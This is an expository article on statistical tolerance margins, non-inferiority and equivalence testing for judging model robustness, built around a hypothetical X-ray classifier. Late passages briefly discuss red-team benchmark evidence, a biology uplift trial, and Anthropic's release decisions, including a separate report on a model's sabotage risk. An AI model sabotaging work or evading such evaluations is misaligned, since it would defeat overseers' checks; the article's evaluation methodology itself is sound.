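# Tolerance margins in tests of model robustness: how much loss of performance to accept before calling a model unsuitable

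## Why a robustness test needs a tolerated loss

A tolerance margin is the largest loss of performance, fixed before the test, that an evaluator will accept from a machine-learning model. Evaluators use margins when a model is used on data unlike its original test data, or when an updated version replaces an older one. Performance rarely stays exactly the same in either case, so a rule that allowed no loss would reject almost every model. Without a stated limit, however, an evaluator could excuse any loss.

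A hypothetical classifier labels 90% of chest X-rays correctly at the hospital where its developers tested it. It would probably be less accurate at a new hospital that wants to use it, where the scanners and patients are different. Its original accuracy is typical of the field, as the systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* found a median of 89.4% among studies that measured accuracy. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average on external data, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. Models can also lose accuracy within a single setting as patients and clinical practice change, as Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) describe in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*.

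Definitions of robustness already allow for some loss of performance. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, ask that a model maintain its performance "with graceful degradation" as test data grow less like the training data. They don't specify how much degradation counts as graceful, and the new hospital needs a number to decide whether the model is suitable.

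### The quantities in the test

The source distribution is the population of cases on which developers tested the model, here the scans from the original hospital. The target distribution is the population on which the model will be used, here the scans from the new hospital. The true loss, d, is accuracy on the source minus accuracy on the target, so a positive d means the model does worse on the target. Papers on monitoring often replace accuracy with risk, the average penalty per prediction. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate, and d is the increase in that rate from source to target.

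Nobody can observe d directly, since that would take the correct label of every scan the new hospital will ever make. The evaluator works from samples. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled scans from each hospital, and the classifier gets 900 right at the original hospital and 870 at the new one. The observed loss, d̂, is 3 percentage points. Another 2,000 scans would give a somewhat different figure, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that sampling error:

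SE = √[ p_S(1 − p_S)/n_S + p_T(1 − p_T)/n_T ]

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of scans, with S for source and T for target. The standard error is 1.4 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to d̂ gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 5.3 points, and subtracting them gives a lower bound of 0.7. If the test were repeated many times with new random samples, about 95% of the upper bounds computed this way would lie above the true loss.

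A hypothesis test turns these numbers into a decision. The evaluator starts with a null hypothesis and rejects it in favour of an alternative hypothesis only if the data would be surprising if the null were true. The most familiar null hypothesis is that accuracy has not fallen (d ≤ 0), and its alternative is that accuracy has fallen (d > 0).

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. The evaluator may reject a true null hypothesis (a type I error), so the new hospital turns down a classifier that works as well there as elsewhere. Or the evaluator may fail to reject a false one (a type II error), so the hospital installs a classifier that performs worse there. The significance level, α, is the highest probability of a type I error that the test allows. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that α is part of a study's design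 and does not depend on the data. The P value is calculated from the data and, for this test, is the probability of an observed loss at least as large as d̂ if the true loss were zero and all the other assumptions held.

Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount. If the true loss at the new hospital is 3 points, a test with 1,000 scans from each hospital and α = 0.05 has a power of about 68%, so it would miss the loss roughly one time in three.

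### Why "no difference" is the wrong thing to test

The table gives three hypothetical results for the X-ray classifier. Losses and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Scans per hospital | Accuracy, original → new | Observed loss d̂ | SE | P value for "no loss" | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% → 85% | 5 | 4.7 | 0.14 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 90% → 87% | 3 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 5.3 |
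| 1,000,000 | 90% → 89.9% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.2 |

With a million scans per hospital, a loss of 0.1 points is clearly significant at α = 0.05, yet it means only one extra error in every thousand scans, which few hospitals would notice. A million labelled cases is a lot for radiology, though not for a spam filter. Two real populations almost never give exactly the same accuracy, so with a large enough sample, the test will reject nearly any model whose accuracy has fallen at all. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* lists this among the basic limits of significance testing, noting that a trivial effect is sufficient for rejection when the test has enough power. Greenland and colleagues add that in large studies, small violations of the assumptions can also lead to rejection. For instance, if the new hospital's sample came mostly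 from one ward, the result might be significant because of that ward rather than a loss of accuracy across the hospital.

With 100 scans per hospital, the opposite problem arises. An observed loss of 5 points, or 50% more errors, gives P = 0.14, which would usually be reported as "no significant difference". Yet the upper bound shows that the data are compatible with a loss of more than 12 points. The test has only about 28% power to detect a true loss of 5 points, so it would miss such a loss more than 70% of the time. Greenland and colleagues write that large effects in small studies can be "drowned in noise". A non-significant result therefore does not establish that the classifier is as good at the new hospital. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* makes the same point about drug trials and recommends tests designed to show equivalence or non-inferiority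 instead.

Passing a model whenever the test finds no significant loss also gives developers who want a pass an incentive to collect as few labelled cases as possible.

### The margin

Both failures come from comparing the loss with zero, when the hospital needs to know whether the loss is too large. The margin, m, is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. Suppose the new hospital's radiologists review the classifier's output and can cope with two more errors per hundred scans. Then m is 2 points, and the evaluator must decide whether d ≤ 2 or d > 2. Either can be the null hypothesis, and the choice determines whether someone has to prove that the model is safe or that it is harmful.

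The 2-point margin changes how the three results should be interpreted. With a million scans, the loss is statistically significant but tolerable, because its upper bound of 0.2 points is far below the margin. With 100 scans, the bounds run from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 12.7, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the true loss exceeds the margin. With 1,000 scans, the bounds are losses of 0.7 and 5.3 points, which show that accuracy has fallen but not whether the loss is tolerable.

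Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, include the margin in the formal statement of the problem. They compare the risk on the target with the risk on the source plus a tolerance that the user specifies in advance. A shift is harmful if the target risk exceeds that sum and benign otherwise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the same definition for a risk averaged over time. Fixing the margin beforehand matters because an evaluator who has already seen a loss of 3 points can find grounds for a margin of 4.

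Evaluators who don't state a margin tend to apply one anyway. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic models, compares accuracy on internal and external data in a table. It labels a fall from 97.5% to 95.8% as "retained" and a fall from 92.5% to 90.2% as a "small drop". A cut-off between 1.7 and 2.3 percentage points would produce those labels. A reader who needed a stricter or looser cut-off would have to compare the accuracy figures themselves.

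### A change in the data is not yet a loss

Many monitoring systems test whether incoming data differ from the old data instead of measuring d, usually because correct labels arrive late or never (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Guan and colleagues distinguish data monitoring from model monitoring with labels. In data monitoring, the null hypothesis is that two input distributions are equal. In model monitoring with labels, the evaluator checks whether performance has dropped more than a preset threshold below its baseline.

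Data can change without making a classifier less accurate, as an example from Podkopaev and Ramdas shows. Two classes of points form round clouds, centred two standard deviations to the left and right of a vertical line. At first 70% of the points belong to the right-hand class, and later only 30% do. Any reasonable drift detector would detect this change. But a classifier that splits the plane along the line misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its accuracy is 97.7% whatever the mix. Accuracy can also fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same, for example if new clinical guidelines change the diagnosis that goes with the same patient features.

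A drift score measures how much the data have changed, but not whether the model's performance has risen or fallen. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) makes this point about tissue images, where a new scanner or stain raises the score whether or not the model's performance falls. In a starker example, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, used income data from the 1994 US census. They gave a pretrained model for tabular data examples of men's records and then had it classify women's. Its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors in their comparison still raised the alarm on practically every batch.

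The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from radio engineering. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses pilots, symbols whose transmitted values the receiver knows in advance, to estimate how the path between a phone and a base station distorts a signal. To estimate the model's error without ground truth, their monitor hides some pilots from the model, has the model reconstruct them, compares the result with what the antennas received, and subtracts the expected noise. They compared this monitor with two drift detectors, one for the model's inputs and one for its internal activations, and tuned all three to raise an alarm in 5% of windows under a reference condition. They called a condition harmful if the model's mean squared error was at least 1.5 times its reference value, and benign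 if it was at most 1.2 times.

One simulated radio environment was absent from the training data but barely affected the model's error, which stayed between 0.99 and 1.09 times the reference. The activation drift detector still flagged 59% of its windows. The input drift detector flagged 43% of windows in another harmless environment, but only 13% in one where the model had degraded severely. Across all conditions, the error monitor raised an alarm in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones, compared with 58% and 34% for the activation drift detector and 38% and 31% for the input drift detector.

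When Darabi and colleagues averaged over five windows, the error monitor improved to 96% and 8%, while the benign alarm rates of the drift detectors rose to 60% and 53%. As in the million-scan problem, a detector that looks for any difference finds more harmless differences as its data grow. The results come from simulations, and this comparison uses a single training run. Neither rate includes conditions between the two cut-offs, where the decision is hardest, so all three methods probably look better than they are. Despite these limitations, the gap between the error monitor and the drift detectors is wide.

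### Acceptable is not the same as uncertain

A tolerance margin differs from an allowance for sampling error, although both set how far accuracy may fall before the drop counts as a problem. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 14 datasets into benign and harmful shifts, using as their threshold the largest drop that chance might plausibly produce if nothing had changed. With N test cases and a 5% error rate, this threshold is √(ln 20 / N), or 4.8 points for N = 1,280. One dataset records a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.9%, and the shift counts as benign.

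This convention is defensible, and deliberately cautious, for sorting benchmark datasets. It does not work as a statement of what a user can accept, because the threshold depends on the sample size. At N = 12,800 the threshold would be 1.5 points, and the same loss at the bank would be classed as harmful. At N = 128 it would be 15.3 points, and a fall from 98.8% to 87.1% in the bird photograph dataset would be classed as benign. The bank's loss is also not plausibly noise. If the 1,280 cases in each group are independent draws, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the loss is more than three times that. The bank might be content with 86% accuracy, but the formula includes no term for what the bank needs.

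Podkopaev and Ramdas use separate symbols for the tolerance and the allowances for sampling error. Their procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the source risk and a lower confidence bound on the target risk, and it raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The allowances for sampling error shrink as labelled cases accumulate, but the tolerance stays at the value the user chose. Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to use test sets large enough that random fluctuations are "sufficiently small", and how small that is depends on the tolerance. A standard error of 1.4 points is small compared with a tolerance of 10 points but far too large for a tolerance of 1 point.

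## Whether safety or harm has to be proved

With 1,000 scans from each hospital, the confidence bounds on the X-ray classifier's loss were 0.7 and 5.3 points, so the loss could be below or above the new hospital's 2-point margin. One manager could refuse the classifier because nobody has shown that its loss is within the margin, and another could install it because nobody has shown that its loss exceeds the margin. Both would be right about the data, but the first takes as the null hypothesis that the loss is too large, and the second that it is acceptable.

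### The two null hypotheses

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the model loses too much (H₀: d > m), and the alternative is that its loss is tolerable (H₁: d ≤ m). At α = 0.05, the model passes only if the upper confidence bound on its loss is at most the margin:

d̂ + 1.645 × SE ≤ m

A type I error here means passing a model whose performance loss exceeds the margin, so α limits the probability of approving an unsuitable model. *Suitability Filter* (2025), a method for checking classifiers on new data, uses this kind of test.

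A harm-detection test reverses the hypotheses (H₀: d ≤ m, H₁: d > m). The model fails only if the lower confidence bound exceeds the margin:

d̂ − 1.645 × SE > m

When harm has to be proved, a type I error means failing a model whose loss is tolerable. The test limits the probability of this error to α, but α does not limit how often a harmful model passes.

Each null hypothesis covers a range of losses. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calculates the P value for a non-inferiority test at the edge of that range, where the true loss equals the margin and a wrong rejection is most likely. A model exactly at the margin therefore has about a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test and a 95% chance of avoiding an alarm in a harm-detection test.

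The table applies both tests to the X-ray classifier, assuming that it was right on 90% of scans at the original hospital and that the margin is 2 points.

| Scans per hospital | Correct at new hospital: passes non-inferiority test | Neither test rejects its null | Fails harm-detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 902 or more | 856 to 901 | 855 or fewer |
| 100 | 95 or more | 80 to 94 | 79 or fewer |

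With 1,000 scans, the classifier has to score slightly higher at the new hospital than at the old one to pass the non-inferiority test, even though the hospital would accept a true loss of 2 points. The harm-detection test flags the classifier only if the observed loss is at least 4.5 points. The actual result, 870 correct, is between these two limits.

With too little data, a non-inferiority test therefore does not approve the model, while a harm-detection test raises no alarm. Requiring a non-inferiority test removes developers' incentive to collect few labelled cases. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, which concerns genetically modified crops, describes this as the advantage of requiring proof of safety, because anyone who wants to demonstrate safety must then run experiments with enough statistical power.

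A test that finds no harm can still be good evidence of safety if it would probably have detected harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would have less than a 5% chance of giving none on 299 prompts. Finding no harmful answers on all 520 therefore rules out a rate that high at the 5% level, which amounts to passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on 520 prompts about 59% of the time. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, and it applies to real use only if they resemble what users ask.

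### Three rules for releasing a model

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. A company must decide whether to replace its working model, the incumbent, with an updated candidate. The candidate's true loss on the chosen score is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The loss is four times the most the company will accept, so releasing the candidate would be a mistake.

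The company might release any candidate unless a test detects harm. This "no detected harm" rule allows an observed loss of up to 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10, or 0.214. Observed losses scatter around the true loss of 0.20, and slightly more than half fall below 0.214, so the company would release the candidate with a probability of about 0.558.

A non-inferiority rule requires an observed loss of at most 0.05 − 1.645 × 0.10, or −0.114, so the candidate has to score better than the incumbent by at least 0.114 in the test. Such a result is more than three standard errors from the true loss and has a probability of about 0.00083, or one in 1,200.

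The company could also ignore sampling error and release the candidate whenever the observed loss is at most 0.05. Zhang and colleagues list this point-estimate rule but don't give a probability for it. Under the same normal model, the probability is 0.067. The last column of the table covers a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

| Rule | Largest observed loss that allows release | Probability of release if true loss is 0.20 | Probability of release if true loss is 0 |
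|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | 0.214 | 0.558 | 0.984 |
| Point estimate | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.691 |
| Non-inferiority | −0.114 | 0.00083 | 0.126 |

The non-inferiority rule gives strong protection against accepting an unsuitable model, but it rejects a perfectly good one 87% of the time because the standard error, 0.10, is twice the margin.

A noisier test makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass. If the standard error doubles to 0.20, the harmful candidate's chance of release rises from 0.558 to 0.815. If it halves to 0.05, the chance falls to 0.088. Under the point-estimate rule, doubling the standard error raises the chance from 0.067 to 0.227, and more noise would push it towards one half. Under the non-inferiority rule, doubling the standard error raises the chance from 0.00083 to 0.0083, but the chance can't exceed 0.05 however noisy the test is.

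Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate whose true loss of 0.022 was just over the margin of 0.02, using 512 test examples. Over 20,000 trials, the no-detected-harm rule released it 92.7% of the time, the point-estimate rule 41.2% and an exact non-inferiority test 2.9%. Releasing this model would do little damage, because it exceeds the margin by only 0.002. The example with a true loss of 0.20 is the stronger argument against the no-detected-harm rule, because there the rule releases a model with a large loss more than half the time.

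### Choosing between the rules

Crop scientists van der Voet, Perry and colleagues compared the same three rules years earlier in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (2011), using terms from factory inspection. A test that requires proof of safety limits the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad product, while one that requires proof of harm limits the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one. They described the point estimate as a "shared risk" rule because it gives a borderline product a 50% chance of being accepted.

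The case for non-inferiority is strongest when wrongly releasing a model would do serious harm that is hard to reverse. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which discusses experiments on whether an AI model helps people carry out harmful tasks, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and that any claim of safety needs evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance. Non-inferiority also suits replacements that don't need to be more accurate. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) give the example of a candidate that is cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret than the model it would replace, so its users need to know only that it is not meaningfully worse.

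The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* takes this approach to field studies of pesticides for which simpler tests have not excluded a high risk. The null hypothesis is that the harm to bees exceeds the agreed limit. If there is too little evidence to reject it, the conclusion is that the risk is high, so the guidance does not need to recommend a minimum sample size. How strong the proof of safety must be still depends on the choice of α. For foraging behaviour, the limit is a 10% reduction and α is 0.2, so a pesticide exactly at the limit would have a 20% chance of passing, four times the chance at the conventional α of 0.05.

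Harm detection makes more sense when false alarms or withdrawals are disruptive. A hospital that already relies on a classifier may have to retrain staff, delay diagnoses or return to a slower system if it switches the classifier off. If the hospital checks performance every week, even a small false alarm rate per check would produce many needless investigations. This is why Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, which is designed for repeated checks on a model in use, tests for harm. However, the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is safe, especially when labelled cases are scarce.

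The decision an evaluator makes when neither test rejects its null hypothesis matters as much as the two error rates. If a company can keep using an incumbent that works, it loses only the improvement the new model might have brought while it waits for more evidence. If nobody would read the scans overnight without a classifier, refusing it could harm patients. An evaluator can sensibly require non-inferiority before release and use harm detection afterwards, provided that the model passed the first test. Otherwise, the evaluator could release a model because a test detected no harm, then monitor it only for harm, without ever requiring evidence that it was acceptable.

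The point-estimate rule is reasonable in fewer cases, when the two errors are about equally serious, there is no prior reason to favour either answer, and someone must decide now. It guarantees a low rate of neither wrong releases nor wrong rejections. With very large samples, though, all three rules usually agree.

### When a gain matters as much as a loss

A non-inferiority test sets no limit on improvement, which suits the X-ray classifier. For other purposes, an unexpected gain is also a problem. van der Voet and colleagues mention alternative formulations of a drug, whose measured behaviour in the body must stay within a factor of 1.25 of the original's. A formulation that delivers far more of the drug could be as unsuitable as one that delivers too little. If a developer replaces the language model that grades other models' answers, and the new grader gives higher scores to the same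 answers, later models will seem to have improved when only the grading has changed.

An equivalence test covers both directions. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin either way (d ≤ −m or d ≥ m), and the alternative is that it lies between −m and m. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the null hypothesis d ≥ m and the other tests d ≤ −m, each at level α, and the evaluator declares equivalence only if both are rejected. Hemerik explains that running two tests requires no correction because the true difference cannot satisfy both d ≥ m and d ≤ −m, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most α.

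*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) shows that, at α = 0.05, an evaluator can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval. The two versions count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and m. The interval covers 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end. For the classifier tested on a million scans per hospital, the interval runs from a loss of 0.03 points to a loss of 0.17, well inside the margin of ±2.

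Lakens illustrates the method with a psychology experiment. An earlier study had found that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgements much harsher. In a replication with 184 participants, the two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant difference. With a margin of 0.384 scale points, the two one-sided tests gave P values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication ruled out effects as large as the margin.

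AI researchers also use the method. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies TOST to eight models with similar scores, using a margin of 5 percentage points and repeating the analysis at 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale to test whether two conditions give practically the same scores.

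Lakens notes that an evaluator can set different limits for losses and gains, or remove one of them. Without a limit on gains, the equivalence test becomes a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the loss is within its limit.

### What an inconclusive result means

Failing a non-inferiority test does not show that a model is unsuitable. The test starts from the hypothesis that the model's loss of performance is too large, and the evaluator did not collect enough evidence to reject it. As Hemerik puts it, when we do not reject a null hypothesis, "we simply do not make a claim at all". To show that the model is unsuitable, the evaluator would need a lower confidence bound on the loss that exceeds the margin.

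An evaluator can check this by running the harm-detection test on the same data. Only one of the two null hypotheses is true, because the loss either exceeds the margin or doesn't. The chance of wrongly rejecting the true one therefore stays at or below α. The result is "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "inconclusive". For the candidate with no true loss in the release example, the probabilities of these results are about 13%, 2% and 86%. Most failures to pass would come from noise in the test rather than a fault in the candidate.

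Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify updated versions with a margin of 3 points for each digit, using only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Their test used a cautious confidence bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. At α = 0.05 with 36 images, that bound is about 41 points above the observed loss, so an update had to gain about 38 points to pass. This was practically impossible because the incumbents already had an average accuracy of 94.8%. Two kinds of candidate averaged 94.9% and 94.8%, and every candidate failed. The experiment shows that the fallback to the incumbent works, but provides almost no evidence about whether the updates were acceptable.

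A reader told only that a result is "inconclusive" could miss a large and clear disadvantage. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, a study of non-inferiority trials, describes a comparison of antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis. Antibiotics did worse by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 32.9). Under the standard scheme for interpreting such trials, the result was still inconclusive because the interval did not lie wholly beyond the margin.

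The same care applies when a study finds no significant harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759), but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes a doubling of novices' success rate but excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an increase matters, and someone has to decide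 that before seeing the results.

After an inconclusive result, the evaluator can still report which losses the data rule out, which for the classifier tested on 1,000 scans are those above 5.3 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence, because they come from the data instead of a margin fixed beforehand. In one of its comparisons, the bound was so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive. The hospital likewise should not raise its margin to 5.3 points and announce that the classifier has passed.

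Collecting more data is the obvious remedy, but repeated testing raises the chance of accepting an unsuitable model. If a classifier's true loss of performance is exactly at the margin, and a hospital tests it on five separate samples and accepts it after any pass, the chance of acceptance is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single test. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each new attempt as a new test, which needs fresh data or a plan for repeated testing written in advance. The plan could divide α between the attempts, for example 0.025 for each of two. The developer can also improve the model before trying again, or compare both models on the same cases to get a more precise estimate. The company keeps the incumbent until the new model passes.

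Another option is to release the model under tighter conditions, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its safety policy required stronger protections for models that had reached certain dangerous capabilities and for models not yet shown to be sufficiently far below them. The company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached those capabilities, so it released the model with the stronger protections and continued testing. The protections were aimed at theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A hospital could similarly let the classifier make suggestions while a radiologist still reads every scan.

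Such conditions help only if they would limit the damage from an unsuitable model, and the evidence still has to be judged. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a different threshold, for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk so as not to rely on that assessment alone. Neither decision was a formal non-inferiority test, with a numerical margin and a stated α, so outsiders cannot calculate how likely the company was to approve a model that should have failed.

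## The trade-off between significance level, margin and sample size

With 1,000 scans from each hospital, the X-ray classifier's test was always likely to be inconclusive. Even a classifier that lost no accuracy at the new hospital would have only a 44% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. The hospital could have calculated that chance before anyone labelled a scan, because it depends only on the margin, the significance level, the standard error and the true loss.

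### From the pass rule to the sample size

In large samples, the distribution of the observed loss d̂ is close to a normal curve centred on the true loss d, with the standard error as its standard deviation. A non-inferiority test needs a cut-off that a model exactly at the margin would get under with probability α. On a normal curve centred on m, that cut-off is m − z(1−α) × SE, where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The model passes if d̂ is no higher than the cut-off, which rearranges to the earlier pass rule, now for any α:

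d̂ + z(1−α) × SE ≤ m

The multiplier z(1−α) is 1.282 for α = 0.10, 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 2.326 for α = 0.01.

To find the power, keep the cut-off where it is and centre the curve on the model's true loss d instead. The model passes with the required probability if the gap between d and m is wide enough, measured in standard errors:

(m − d) / SE = z(1−α) + z(power)

With n independent cases in each dataset and accuracies p₁ and p₂, substituting the earlier formula for the standard error and solving for n gives the sample size per dataset:

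n = (z(1−α) + z(power))² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (m − d)²

*A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (Tang, 2018) gives the same formula in a general form that also covers other outcomes.

Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate at both hospitals, so there is no true loss. The hospital sets m at 2 points and α at 0.05, and wants 80% power. The two z values, 1.645 and 0.842, add up to 2.486, which squares to 6.18. The variance term is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the squared margin is 0.0004. The test therefore needs about 2,780 scans from each hospital. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

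| Setting changed | Scans needed per hospital |
|---|---|
| None (m = 2, α = 0.05, power 80%, d = 0) | 2,780 |
| α = 0.10 | 2,030 |
| α = 0.025 | 3,530 |
| α = 0.01 | 4,500 |
| Power 90% | 3,850 |
| Margin of 1 point | 11,100 |
| True loss of 1 point | 11,600 |
| True loss of 1.5 points | 47,400 |
| True gain of 1 point | 1,180 |

The distance between the true loss and the margin affects the sample size most, because the formula squares it. Halving that distance quadruples the sample, whereas cutting α from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies it by only 2.5. The table includes α = 0.025 because many evaluators use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, tests non-inferiority this way. An evaluator who plans for α = 0.05 and then reports a two-sided 95% interval will have too few cases.

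The hospital can choose every input except the true loss. Hong and colleagues, who study testing and sample size for prediction models, treat the anticipated difference as just as critical as the margin. Planning for no loss makes sense for a software change that should not affect accuracy, but it is optimistic for a classifier moving to a new hospital, since such models usually lose some accuracy on external data. If the hospital expects a loss of 1 point, it needs 11,600 scans or a better classifier.

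The formula also assumes that both samples are the same size, but often the original test is already over and its sample size is fixed. If the original hospital had so many scans that the model's accuracy there was known almost exactly, the new hospital would need only about 1,390 scans for 80% power. If the original test used 1,000 scans, no number of new ones could give 80% power, because the sampling error in the original accuracy is already too large. Testing two versions of a model on the same cases can require far fewer cases, but it needs a different formula.

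The required sample size also depends on the model's accuracy p, through the term p(1−p), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector of AI-generated speech, made by the company where most of them work, is equally accurate on different groups of recordings. To pass, the 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy had to lie within 2 points of zero in either direction. As a baseline, they split each of four sets of 2,560 recordings at random into halves of 1,280, so any difference between the halves was noise. The two sets of AI-generated speech, with accuracy above 99%, passed, while the two sets of human speech, with accuracy near 97%, failed. At 97%, halves of that size with the same true accuracy would fail about 70% of the time. When they split all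 10,240 recordings into halves of 5,120, the halves passed.

The normal curve is an approximation. Lakkis and Lakkis (2022) warn in *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* that common intervals based on it are too lenient, especially when the proportions exceed 80%, as the classifier's do. They recommend a test that uses exact binomial probabilities. The choice makes little difference with 2,780 scans and a few hundred errors at each hospital, but it could decide the result with 100 scans and ten errors.

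### How the significance level and margin substitute for each other

With 2,780 scans per hospital, the standard error is 0.8 points. The table gives the chance of passing with a margin of 2 points.

| True loss | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 89% | 80% | 57% |
| 1 point | 49% | 35% | 14% |
| 2 points | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 points | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

At α = 0.05, a classifier with a true loss of 1 point fails the test about two times in three, even though the hospital would accept that loss. Raising α to 0.10 would make such a classifier more likely to pass, but would also raise the chance of passing a classifier whose true loss equals the margin from 5% to 10%.

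A wider margin has much the same effect as a higher α. Suppose the observed loss is 1 point. The smallest margin that the classifier could pass is then 1 + z(1−α) × 0.8:

| α | Smallest margin that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 points |
| 0.05 | 2.3 points |
| 0.01 | 2.9 points |

Different pairs of α and m can give identical tests. With a margin of 2 points and α = 0.05, the classifier passes if its observed loss is at most 0.68 points. A margin of 1.7 points with α = 0.10 gives the same cut-off, and so does a margin of 2.5 points with α = 0.01. Someone who saw only which classifiers passed could not tell which pair the hospital had used.

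The pairs stop being interchangeable when the sample size changes. With 100,000 scans from each hospital, a classifier with a true loss of 2 points would pass over 90% of the time under the 2.5-point margin, and less than 0.1% of the time under the 1.7-point margin. With only 100 scans from each, the pair with the wider margin is harder to pass because its α is stricter. With enough data, only the margin matters. The margin therefore determines how much true loss the hospital would accept, and α determines how much risk of error it takes when it has to estimate that loss from a sample.

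The significance level and the margin also differ in how well they carry over to other problems. A 5% chance of a wrong approval means the same thing for a speech detector as for a drug, but a loss of 2 points does not. Müller and colleagues describe their test as stricter than three large clinical trials, partly because the trials had wider margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points, but those margins applied to outcomes such as recurrent blood clots or a second course of antibiotics. A narrower margin on a detector's accuracy is stricter in a useful sense only if the harms are comparable.

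### Why both must be fixed beforehand

With an observed loss of 1 point, a margin of 2 points and a standard error of 0.8, the P value for the non-inferiority test is 0.106. After seeing this result, the hospital could make the classifier pass by raising α to 0.11 or widening the margin to 2.4 points.

Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, calculate how far error rates can exceed the claimed significance level when a researcher chooses that level after seeing the P value. They imagine a field with two accepted levels, 0.005 and 0.05, where a researcher claims the stricter one whenever P is at most 0.005. If the null hypothesis is true, every result reported at the 0.005 level is a false rejection, so the error rate among those reports is 100%. They also calculate the average ratio of the actual error rate to the claimed one, which should be at most 1 but here is 0.005/0.005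 + 0.045/0.05, or 1.9. If the researcher may claim any level up to 0.05 and always picks one equal to P, the average ratio is infinite.

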